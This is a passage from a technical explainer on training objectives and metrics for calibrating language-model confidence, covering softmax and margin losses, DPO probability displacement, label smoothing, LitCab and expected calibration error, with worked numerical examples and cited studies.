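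In tests on image classifiers and 196 tabular datasets, the rule generally gave a lower final loss than ordinary early stopping, though the results were noisier on small or easy tabular datasets. The tests did not include language models, for which sets of calibration questions can also be small.

In language models, the best epoch can depend on the confidence measure. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked several measures through ordinary fine-tuning and rated them by the prediction rejection ratio, which is higher when wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the average token probability scored 0.064 before training, 0.364 after one epoch and 0.345 at the end. A measure based on beam search fell from 0.094 to −0.039 and then to −0.238. The ratio measures how well confidence ranks answers, not how well calibrated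 it is, and none of these confidence measures is normalised over candidates. Still, it would be unwise to choose the stopping point with one confidence measure and deploy another.

### A shift the loss cannot detect

If one adds the same constant c to every candidate's score, the softmax loss stays the same:

$$\frac{e^{s(Y)+c}}{\sum_{Y'} e^{s(Y')+c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{s(Y)}}{e^c \sum_{Y'} e^{s(Y')}} = \frac{e^{s(Y)}}{\sum_{Y'} e^{s(Y')}}.$$

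Lowering the scores in the example by 5 gives −9, −8, −7.5 and −5.5. The confidences stay at 0.02, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.80 and the loss stays at 2.22, but the candidates' total probability drops from 0.757 to 0.005. If the model then wrote an answer freely, it would produce one of the four candidates about once in 200 attempts. The total can also fall without a uniform shift. In the step shown in the table above, it fell from 0.757 to 0.537 while the loss improved from 2.22 to 0.99.

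The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from preference training. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses of which raters preferred one. Its loss is closely related to the softmax objective. With two candidates, the softmax loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_+ - s_-), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where s₊ is the score of the correct answer and s₋ that of the wrong one. DPO uses the same formula, except that it measures each score relative to a fixed reference model and multiplies the difference by a constant. It, too, depends only on a difference between scores.

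In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". But when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses even as both become less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven studies that describe this tendency.

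According to Razin and colleagues, the effect is strongest when the model represents the two responses similarly, because lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Near-duplicate candidates probably carry the same risk under the softmax objective, although their experiments did not test this with a full candidate set.

The lost probability matters most if the model will later write its own answers. If the model only chooses from a supplied list, the loss doesn't affect its normalised confidences. Even then, a low total probability across the list is no longer a warning that the right answer is missing.

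### Tracking the total and adding a likelihood term

One can check this by computing the candidates' total probability, M, on validation questions throughout training. Wiegreffe and colleagues call M the probability mass on answer choices. M can exceed 1 if one candidate is the beginning of another, as with "head of government" and "head of government of a country". Including the end-of-answer token in each candidate's score prevents this.

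They also give a rule for when the probability outside the candidates, 1 − M, can't change the model's choice. If it is smaller than the gap between the two most probable candidates, moving all of it to the runner-up would still leave the runner-up in second place. In the four-score example, the outside probability is 0.24 and the gap is 0.52, so the choice is safe. After the shift of −5, the outside probability is 0.995 and the gap is 0.004, so the rule no longer guarantees the choice. Raising the total probability on the candidates does not always improve accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options in the prompt raised the total for all the models whose results they averaged over datasets, but lowered the accuracy of some, including OPT 30B.

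The remedy for a falling total is to add some ordinary likelihood loss with a weight λ. For summed log probabilities, the combined loss is

$$L_{\text{softmax}} - \lambda s(Y) = (1+\lambda)\,L_{\text{softmax}} - \lambda \log M.$$

So the extra term slightly increases the weight on the softmax loss and adds a penalty for lost probability, which is zero when M is 1 and grows as M falls. With λ = 0.1, the shift of −5 would raise the penalty from 0.03 to 0.53. The combined loss is still a proper scoring rule for the confidences, because the penalty depends only on M and not on how the candidates divide it.

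An early precedent is T-Few, a recipe for fine-tuning on 20 to 70 examples, from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022). It was designed for accuracy rather than calibration, and adds three losses with equal weights: ordinary likelihood, a softmax loss over length-normalised candidate scores, and an "unlikelihood" loss that lowers the probability of each token in the wrong answers. Median accuracy on nine datasets was 60.7% with likelihood alone, 62.7% with the softmax loss added, and 63.3% with all three. Using equal weights avoided the need to tune them, which matters when there are too few examples for a validation set.

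A much smaller weight may be better when more data is available. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) added a likelihood term to DPO and tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.5 the two terms were about equal in size at the start of training, but 0.03 gave the best results. The paper measured the quality of chat responses, so for calibration 0.03 is only a starting point for a search.

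When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Adding a likelihood term worked less well than removing the training pairs whose two responses were most similar.

### Brier loss over the candidates

Instead of the log, one can use the Brier score as a training loss. Summed over the candidate set, it is

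$$B = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2.$$

This is Brier's original form, which ranges from 0 to 2. Like the softmax loss, it is a proper scoring rule, but the two differ in how strongly they react to mistakes. The gradient of the Brier loss is

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial s_k} = 2p_k\Bigl[(p_k - t_k) - \sum_j p_j(p_j - t_j)\Bigr].$$

For the four candidates above, B is 1.44 and the gradients are −0.03, −0.06, −0.31 and 0.40. Training would still raise the correct answer and lower the strongest wrong one. But it would also slightly raise the two weak wrong candidates, because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total.

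The factor p_k at the front has a larger effect. With two candidates and a confidence of 0.001 in the correct one, the softmax gradient on the correct score is −0.999 and the Brier gradient is about −0.004. A model trained with the Brier loss therefore learns very little from its most confident mistakes. This is useful when the answer key is wrong, but harmful when the model is wrong and has to unlearn the mistake. With a confidence of 0.99 in the correct answer, the gradients are −0.01 and −0.0004. The Brier loss widens an already large gap between the scores more slowly, but like the softmax loss, it keeps falling as the confidence approaches 1, so it does not remove the cause of overconfidence.

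A related method applies the Brier score to confidence that the model states in words. In *ConfTuner* (2025), the model chooses a confidence token that stands for a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the average squared error across these tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model splits its probability equally between "50%" and "90%" and its answer is wrong, the loss is (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53. For answers that are right 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when all the probability is on "70%". This method needs no list of rival answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) similarly includes a Brier term in a reinforcement-learning reward.

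### Label smoothing

Label smoothing attacks the cause of the overconfidence by replacing the target of 1 with something lower. With K candidates and a smoothing rate β, the correct candidate's target is 1 − β + β/K and every other target is β/K. For four candidates and β = 0.1, these are 0.925 and 0.025. The loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k,$$

and the gradient is again p_k − t_k. Training now has a natural stopping point on each question, since the gradient is zero once the correct answer reaches 0.925. The score gap at that point is ln(0.925/0.025), or 3.6. A wider gap raises the loss.

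With smoothing, the loss is no longer a proper scoring rule for the true labels. In the two-candidate example with a 70% success rate, the average target is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.68, so the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.68 instead of 0.7. This bias is small, but it reaches 0.05 for answers that are always right. The amount of smoothing is also the same for easy and hard questions, and it cannot adjust when new data is harder than the training set.

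Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested the technique on language models in a different form. They smoothed the target for each token over the model's whole vocabulary while training it to follow instructions. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the correct token's target is almost exactly 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread thinly over everything else. They trained three models on three instruction datasets, with β = 0 and β = 0.1, and tested them on multiple-choice questions with five worked examples in the prompt. The ECE on MMLU, a broad exam covering many academic subjects, changed as follows:

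| Model | Alpaca data | Tulu 3 data | OpenHermes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

On MMLU and two other tests, the ECE fell in all 27 combinations of model, training data and test, while accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The HellaSwag figures for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B after training on Alpaca are identical in all six entries, which looks like a copying error, so one of those results is doubtful, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on it. A more important limitation is that the main comparison is with unsmoothed training rather than temperature scaling, which needs no retraining.

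Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. Among three LLaMA3 models, the benefit shrank as the parameter count fell from 8 billion to 3 billion to 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to an upper limit on how concentrated the token probabilities can be, which depends on the size of the model's internal representation. A model with a small representation and a large vocabulary has difficulty putting nearly all its probability on one token, so it is less prone to overconfidence and smoothing has less to correct. This limit should matter much less with four candidates instead of a whole vocabulary.

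Vocabulary smoothing also takes more memory, because its loss includes the raw output for every token in the vocabulary, not just the correct one. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, a standard optimised implementation needed 16,000 MB with smoothing and 8,000 MB without. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU program that reduced this to 1,164 MB in both cases. Smoothing over a candidate set avoids this problem because it uses only the candidate scores that the softmax objective has already computed.

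### Soft target distributions

Label smoothing gives every question the same softened target. When better information about a question is available, the question can have its own target distribution. For example, if seven of ten experts choose the first answer, two the second and one the third, the targets could be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss and gradient have the same form as before, and the loss is lowest when the model's confidences match the targets. This removes the pressure towards a confidence of 1, but the model also learns any errors in the targets. If all ten experts shared a misconception, the model would learn to give the wrong answer high confidence.

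*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tests soft targets on prompts for which the right distribution is known exactly. The model must produce one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. Calibration here means that the model's outputs follow that distribution, not that its confidence matches how often it is right.

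To train on whole answers, they convert the distribution into a target for each token. Suppose the possible outputs are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token. The targets for the first digit are 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "2". After a "1", the targets are 0.4 for "0" and 0.6 for "2". As an alternative to these soft targets, they tested drawing numbers from the distribution and training the model on each as if it were the one correct answer.

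Both methods worked about equally well. Across 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, the typical distance between the model's numbers and the intended distribution fell by a median factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. This fits the argument about proper scoring rules. Single labels do not cause overconfidence if the same prompt is repeated with new labels in the right proportions, because the model then learns them. The softmax objective causes overconfidence on ordinary questions because the label is the same each time.

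Soft targets made training more efficient, since each example contains the whole distribution instead of one draw from it. In the main experiments, the soft-target method took 189 training steps and the sampling method took 1,988. With the same number of steps, however, Baldelli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. Both methods weakened other abilities, most clearly on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, where scores fell substantially. This may be because the training consisted entirely of short answers without reasoning.

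## The margin objective

Under the margin objective, each wrong candidate whose score comes within τ of the correct answer's adds its shortfall to the loss. For a question X with the correct answer Y, Jiang and colleagues write it as

$$L(X,Y) = \sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X) \setminus Y} \max\bigl(0,\ \tau + s(Y') - s(Y)\bigr),$$

where the sum covers only the wrong candidates. Each term is a hinge: it is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line.

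The four candidates from the softmax example have scores of −4, −3, −2.5 and −0.5, and the third is correct. With τ = 1, the three wrong candidates add 0, 0.5 and 3.0, so the loss is 3.5. The last two columns again show what would happen if one could subtract the gradient from the scores directly:

| Candidate | Score | Term in the loss | Gradient | New score | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
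| 1 | −4.0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 3 (correct) | −2.5 | none | −2 | −0.5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.26 |

The first candidate already trails the correct answer by 1.5, so it gets no gradient. The second and fourth both get a gradient of 1, although the fourth is about twelve times as probable. Under the softmax objective, their gradients were 0.07 and 0.80. After one step, the correct answer leads the fourth candidate by exactly 1 and the loss is zero. A second step would change nothing, whereas the softmax objective would keep widening the gap.

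The gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is minus the number of wrong candidates inside the margin. A question with ten such candidates therefore affects the correct score five times as much as a question with two. Dividing the loss by the number of wrong candidates may help if the sets differ in size. Reworded duplicates are an even bigger problem than before. If "public official" is correct and "public officials" is the only candidate inside the margin, their gradients cancel completely on the word "public", and the model learns only to prefer the singular.

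Like the softmax objective, this loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't change when all the scores fall by the same amount. Adding the same likelihood term can guard against such a fall.

### How τ limits confidence

The loss is zero once every gap is at least τ. If there are K candidates and every gap is exactly τ, the normalised confidence in the correct answer is

$$\frac{e^{\tau}}{e^{\tau} + K - 1}.$$

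This gives the following values:

| Margin τ | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

So the same τ corresponds to different confidences for candidate sets of different sizes. For a target confidence of c, solving the formula for τ gives τ = ln(c(K − 1)/(1 − c)). For a confidence of 0.9, τ is 2.2 with two candidates and 3.3 with four.

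These values are the lowest confidences at which the loss is zero. The confidence can be higher if some wrong candidates trail by more than τ, as in the worked example, where it reached 0.70. The loss never lowers a confidence that is already too high. If a model starts with a gap of 8 on a question it gets right, the gradient for that question is zero, whereas label smoothing would narrow the gap.

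The stopping point may explain why margin training leads to less overconfidence than softmax training. Doubling all the scores can keep lowering the softmax loss, but it gains nothing once the margin loss has reached zero. *The Devil is in the Margin*, which proposes a margin-based form of label smoothing, blames cross-entropy for the same problem in neural networks generally. (Cross-entropy is the softmax objective applied to a fixed list of classes.)

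### The same gap for 60% and 95%

A loss that stops at a fixed gap has a serious weakness if the aim is an accurate probability. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, each with the same two candidates, and let q be the share on which the first candidate is right. If its score is ahead by d, the average loss is

$$E(d) = q\,\max(0,\ \tau - d) + (1-q)\,\max(0,\ \tau + d).$$

When d is between −τ and τ, both terms are active, and the expression simplifies to τ + (1 − 2q)d. If q is above one half, this falls as the gap d widens. When d is above τ, the first term is zero and only (1 − q)(τ + d) remains, which rises with d. The minimum is therefore at d = τ for every q between one half and 1.

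With τ = 1, the average losses at four gaps are:

| Gap d | Confidence | Loss if right 60% of the time | Loss if right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.20 |

In both columns, the accurate confidence has a higher loss than a confidence of 0.73. A model that minimised this loss would be overconfident by 0.13 on the first group and underconfident by 0.22 on the second. Changing τ would only replace 0.73 with another value shared by both groups. The margin objective is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

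### Three or more candidates

With τ = 1, this is the loss that Jason Weston and Chris Watkins proposed in 1998 for support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate classes by as wide a margin as possible and return scores instead of probabilities. Results about their version apply to any τ, because

$$\max(0,\ \tau + s(Y') - s(Y)) = \tau \max\Bigl(0,\ 1 + \tfrac{s(Y')}{\tau} - \tfrac{s(Y)}{\tau}\Bigr).$$

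The best scores for a margin of τ are those for a margin of 1, multiplied by τ.

Wang and Scott (2020), in *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions*, proved that the average loss always has a minimum at which the scores fall in whole steps, with 0 for the top candidates, −1 for the next, and so on, without skipping a step. In effect, the model learns a ranking that can include ties. Four candidates can be divided into steps in only seven ways, if we ignore which candidate goes where and exclude a tie of all four. At τ = 1, the top answer's confidence at such a minimum can therefore take only seven values. These range from 0.30, when three candidates tie for first place, to 0.64, when there are no ties, so even an answer that is right 99% of the time would get a confidence of at most 0.64.

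Wang and Scott also consider the case in which one candidate is the most likely and the others are equally likely. The best ranking then puts the leader one step above the rest, however large its lead. This extends the two-candidate result. With four candidates, a leader that is right 40% of the time and one that is right 97% of the time would both get a confidence of 0.48.

The ranking can even fail to identify the most likely answer. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, showed that with three classes, minimising this loss does not guarantee the most accurate choice, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose three candidates are right 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. At τ = 1, the average losses for the three best rankings are:

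| Ranking | Scores | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| First and second tied, third below | 0, 0, −1 | 1.45 |
| First, then second, then third | 0, −1, −2 | 1.55 |
| First alone, the others tied below | 0, −1, −1 | 1.65 |

The loss is lowest when the first two candidates tie, so the objective does not train the model to choose the one that is right more often.

*An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) gives a description that makes the reason easier to see. A ranking defines a series of growing shortlists. The penalty, which is always one more than the hinge loss, is the length of the first shortlist that contains the right answer plus the lengths of all the shorter ones. With a strict ranking of three candidates, the penalties are 1, 3 and 6, depending on which candidate is right. If the first two tie, they are 2, 2 and 5. The tie therefore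 raises the penalty by 1 when the first candidate is right and lowers it by 1 when either of the others is. In this example the others are right more than half the time, so the tie has a lower average penalty.

This problem can reduce accuracy only on questions where no candidate is right more than half the time. Wang and Scott prove that when one candidate has such a majority, every minimum of the loss gives it the highest score, with no ties. A related loss by Crammer and Singer counts only the highest-scoring wrong candidate, and it guarantees the right choice only when there is a majority. Summing over all wrong candidates also works in some cases without a majority, such as when one candidate is right 40% of the time and three others 20% each.

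The theoretical flaw seems to matter less in practice than one might expect. Wang and Scott cite a comparison of nine multiclass support vector machines by Doğan and colleagues, who recommended the Weston–Watkins version for its accuracy and computational efficiency. It was the only one that succeeded in their simulations both with and without noisy labels. The version by Lee, Lin and Wahba, which does have the theoretical guarantee, failed in one of the noiseless tests.

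(Papers in this field often say that the Weston–Watkins loss is "not calibrated". They mean that minimising it may not lead to the most accurate choice, not that confidence differs from accuracy.)

Squaring each hinge term removes the flaw in the ranking, according to Tewari and Bartlett. It also preserves information about how likely an answer is. With two candidates, the average squared loss for gaps between −τ and τ is

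$$q(\tau - d)^2 + (1-q)(\tau + d)^2,$$

which is lowest at d = τ(2q − 1). At τ = 1, the best gap is 0.2 for an answer that is right 60% of the time and 0.9 for one that is right 95% of the time. The normalised confidences would be 0.55 and 0.71, so they would still be wrong, but they would be in the right order and one could recover q from the gap. Jiang and colleagues used the plain hinge.

### Platt's argument

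Jiang and colleagues justified the margin objective by pointing to support vector machines, whose scores can become reasonably good probabilities after rescaling. Their source is Platt (1999), who first trained a support vector machine and then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to convert its scores into probabilities. Applied to the gap d between two candidates, the curve is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ad + b)}},$$

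where a sets the steepness and b shifts the curve. Temperature scaling with two candidates is the special case in which a = 1/T and b = 0. For anyone implementing the method, Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give a fitting algorithm that avoids numerical problems in the original.

The second step is necessary because the hinge loss can't naturally be interpreted as a probability. The softmax loss is the negative log of a probability, so exponentiating the negative loss recovers the probability. *Probabilistic Methods for Support Vector Machines* applies the same operation to the hinge loss and shows that the two classes' probabilities don't generally sum to 1. With τ = 1 and a suitable constant factor, they sum to 0.65 at a gap of 0, 1 at a gap of 1, and 0.92 at a gap of 2.

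Rescaling uses labelled questions to map a gap to an actual success rate. As with temperature scaling, these questions should be held out from training. After successful margin training, the correct answer leads by at least τ on nearly all the training questions, so a curve fitted to them would treat a gap of τ as near certainty.

However, rescaling can't restore a distinction that the scores have lost. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 95% of the time on the other half, and every question has a gap of 1. Overall, the model is right 77.5% of the time, and a temperature of 0.81 would give every answer a confidence of 0.775. The ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell the safer answers from the riskier ones.

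Platt's method therefore works only if the model has not reached the theoretical minimum, for example because training stopped early. In the two-candidate formula, the average loss falls by 2q − 1 for each unit of gap, which is 0.2 for the 60% group and 0.9 for the 95% group, so the second group's gap grows 4.5 times as fast if the two groups train independently. If training stops when the gaps are 0.2 and 0.9, a sigmoid with a = 3.63 and b = −0.32 gives exactly 0.60 and 0.95. A single temperature of 0.33 comes close, with 0.65 and 0.94. After much longer training, both gaps would be 1, and no curve could give the two groups different probabilities.

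This argument supports margin training followed by rescaling, but has little bearing on margin training alone. Jiang and colleagues tested both and found that the margin objective improved calibration on multiple-choice questions even without rescaling. Temperature scaling then roughly halved the remaining error on their hardest dataset.

### Choosing τ

Anyone repeating the 2021 experiments has to choose a margin. Jiang and colleagues give no value for it in their paper, which uses the same letter for the margin and the temperature. The instructions for their published code, *lm calibration*, explain how to select the softmax or margin objective but give no margin value either.

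In practice, the choice of τ determines which questions affect training. In theory, it should matter little if a temperature is fitted afterwards, because tripling τ triples the best scores and tripling the temperature reverses this. But fine-tuning starts from a trained model whose scores already have a certain scale, and it usually stops well before the minimum. A model with a confidence of 0.99 in one of two candidates has a gap of 4.6 between their scores. If that candidate is correct, the question has no effect at τ = 1 or τ = 3, and training concentrates on mistakes and close calls. At τ = 8, the model would also have to widen gaps that are already large, which would bring back the overconfidence that the margin was supposed to limit.

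The effect of τ also depends on the scoring rule. With summed log probabilities, τ = 1 means that the correct answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as each wrong one. With scores divided by length, and answers of four tokens each, the same τ requires a ratio of e⁴, or about 55. It makes sense to choose the scoring rule first, then try a few values of τ, such as 1, 2 and 3, and compare them on validation questions after fitting a temperature for each.

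### LitCab

The main successor to the margin objective is LitCab, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2023. Jiang and colleagues changed all of their model's weights, which takes a lot of computation as models grow. LitCab keeps the original weights fixed and trains one added linear layer.

Just before a language model chooses a token, it has an internal summary of the text so far, the vector h, from which it computes a raw output, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. LitCab uses the same summary to compute a correction to each logit:

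$$z_t' = z_t + W h_t + b,$$

where z_t is the vector of logits at position t, and W and b are the new weights. A softmax over the corrected logits gives new token probabilities. For Llama2-7B, an open model with about 6.7 billion parameters, h has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the layer has about 131 million weights, or just under 2% of the total.

The weights start at zero, so before training the probabilities are those of the original model. Liu and colleagues also kept the learning rate low and used early stopping. The original model still generates every answer, and the new layer only recalculates the answer's probability, so the answers and their overall accuracy don't change. Confidence is the geometric mean of the corrected token probabilities. It isn't normalised over candidates, so the method needs wrong answers only during training.

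For short-answer questions, the loss compares the reference answer with three of the model's own wrong answers. It has the same form as the one from 2021, except that it uses probabilities instead of log probabilities and fixes the margin at 1:

$$L = \sum_{Y'} \max\bigl(0,\ 1 + \hat{p}(Y') - \hat{p}(Y)\bigr).$$

Here p̂ is the geometric mean, which is always between 0 and 1, so the correct answer can never lead by more than 1. The expression inside the brackets is therefore never negative, and the hinge never clips. It reaches zero only if the correct answer has a probability of 1 and the wrong one a probability of 0. With three wrong answers, the loss is just

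$$L = 3 + \hat{p}(Y'_1) + \hat{p}(Y'_2) + \hat{p}(Y'_3) - 3\hat{p}(Y).$$

For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

This removes the property that made the margin objective attractive, because there is no longer a gap at which training stops. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the first is right 70% of the time. The average loss for the pair is

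$$0.7(1 + \hat{p}_2 - \hat{p}_1) + 0.3(1 + \hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2) = 1 - 0.4(\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2),$$

which is lowest when the first answer has a probability of 1. The same is true for any success rate above one half. At its minimum, the 2021 loss gives all these answers the same moderate confidence, but the LitCab loss gives them complete certainty. If LitCab avoids overconfidence, the credit probably belongs to the small layer, the cautious training and the early stopping more than to the loss.

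### LitCab on eight tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the method with Llama2-7B on eight tasks. The answers are short phrases in Natural Questions (NQ), SciQ and TriviaQA, and sentences in TruthfulQA and WikiQA. QAMPARI questions have many correct answers. BioGen and WikiGen require a paragraph about a person or another subject. GPT-3.5 split each of these paragraphs into separate claims, and GPT-4 checked the claims against Wikipedia passages. Each claim's confidence came from the tokens in the matching part of the paragraph. Training used at most 2,000 questions per task.

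One comparison was with temperature scaling, here applied to the logits of each token. Another was with label smoothing, for which they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The ECE on each task was:

| Task | Original | Label smoothing | Temperature | LitCab | LitCab and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.171 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
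| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.391 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 0.112 | 0.184 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| WikiQA | 0.075 | 0.155 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| BioGen | 0.169 | 0.196 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.243 |
| WikiGen | 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.065 |
| QAMPARI | 0.290 | 0.213 | 0.303 | 0.096 | 0.104 |
| Average | 0.137 | 0.191 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.104 |

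LitCab lowered the average ECE from 0.137 to 0.093 and the average Brier score from 0.213 to 0.197. But more than half of the improvement in ECE, and about two thirds of the improvement in Brier score, came from QAMPARI. Without that task, the average ECE falls from 0.115 to 0.093, a reduction of about a fifth instead of a third. ECE did not change on WikiQA, and the Brier score did not change on SciQ, TriviaQA or WikiQA.

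Adding temperature scaling to LitCab improved calibration slightly on all five tasks with short answers but worsened it on the three with longer answers. On BioGen, the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.243. The probable reason is that the longer tasks have no reference texts, so Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature to the model's own claims, using only the correct ones. Those claims contain no information about how often the model is wrong, and the fitted temperature made the overconfidence worse. This makes temperature scaling look weaker than it would with a better fit. The comparison also omits a Platt sigmoid fitted to the same answers, right and wrong, which would be a harder test for LitCab.

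Label smoothing did badly in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and they suspect overfitting. They used small training sets and compared the fine-tuned model with the original. The results of Huang and colleagues seem to contradict this finding, but Huang and colleagues trained on large instruction datasets and compared smoothed with unsmoothed training.

They also tried three other ways to obtain a confidence on the five tasks with short answers, where LitCab alone had an average ECE of 0.089:

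- When they asked the model to state its confidence in words, the average ECE was 0.46. Llama2-7B may not follow instructions well enough for this.
- A linear layer trained to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly had an average ECE of 0.22.
- For self-consistency, they sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. The average ECE was 0.125, with a better result than LitCab on TruthfulQA (0.060 against 0.105).

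Self-consistency was often better than LitCab at identifying which answers to trust. Among the most confident half of the answers on WikiQA, 63% were right with self-consistency and 40% with LitCab. Self-consistency also did better on NQ and TruthfulQA but worse on SciQ and TriviaQA. Its disadvantage is that it requires generating ten answers for every question.

This measure also tests one of Liu and colleagues' main arguments for training a layer. They write that temperature scaling can't change the order of the model's confidences, so it can't help a user filter out mistakes, whereas LitCab can. But LitCab raised the accuracy of the most confident half only from 45.9% to 46.1% on average over all eight tasks, and lowered it from 50.0% to 47.8% on TriviaQA. LitCab brought the level of the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but by this measure it hardly improved the separation of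 right answers from wrong ones.

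## Measuring the result and the first comparison of the two objectives

LitCab lowered ECE but hardly improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones, so how well a calibration method seems to work can depend on the measure. The same problem affects the first comparison of the softmax and margin objectives, for which Jiang and colleagues reported accuracy and a form of ECE that most later papers do not use.

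### Top-answer ECE and all-candidate ECE

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, always giving one option a confidence of 1 and the other three 0. It gets 70 questions right. Top-answer ECE includes only the 100 chosen options. Their confidence is 1 and their accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.30.

All-candidate ECE counts all 400 options. The 300 rejected options have a confidence of 0, but 30 of them are right, so their accuracy is 0.10 and so is their gap. Weighting the two gaps by the number of options gives

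$$0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.15.$$

The model and its answers are the same in both calculations, but the second figure is half the first. The ratio depends on the number of options. If a model is always certain and gets a share a of its K-option questions right, its all-candidate ECE is

$$\frac{1}{K}(1-a) + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-a}{K-1} = \frac{2(1-a)}{K}.$$

At 70% accuracy, this is 0.30 with two options, 0.15 with four and 0.075 with eight, while the top-answer ECE is 0.30 every time.

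Jiang and colleagues used all-candidate ECE. Top-answer ECE is still the most common calibration measure, according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), so most later figures are on a different scale. Even figures from a paper that defines confidence the same way may not be comparable. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) used the normalised confidence from 2021 but computed ECE only on the chosen answer.

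*Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines class-wise ECE as the average of the separate errors for each class. All-candidate ECE pools the options instead, so errors for different options can cancel out. Suppose a model gives every option a confidence of 0.25, but the right answer is A in 35% of the questions, B in 25%, C in 25% and D in 15%. The all-candidate ECE is zero because a quarter of all the options are right. The gaps for the individual letters are 0.10, 0, 0 and 0.10, so the class-wise ECE is 0.05. A model with a bias towards certain positions could therefore look well calibrated on all-candidate ECE.

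### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram shows the bins used to compute an ECE as bars. Each bar covers a range of confidences, and its height is the accuracy of the answers in that range. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the top of every bar lies on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. A bar that ends below the diagonal indicates overconfidence.

When the diagram includes all candidates, overconfidence in the chosen option appears at both ends. The always-certain model has one bar at the far right with a height of 0.70, below the diagonal, and one at the far left with a height of 0.10, above it. A top-answer diagram for the same test has no bars at the far left, because the most probable of four options always has a confidence of at least 0.25. Printing the number of answers in each bin also helps, since a bar may represent thousands of answers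 or only three.

The number of bins affects the ECE. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 0.62 and 36 of them are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.68 and 29 are right. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.65, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.65 reveals a gap of 0.10 in each half. For this reason, binning generally underestimates the calibration error, as *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes.

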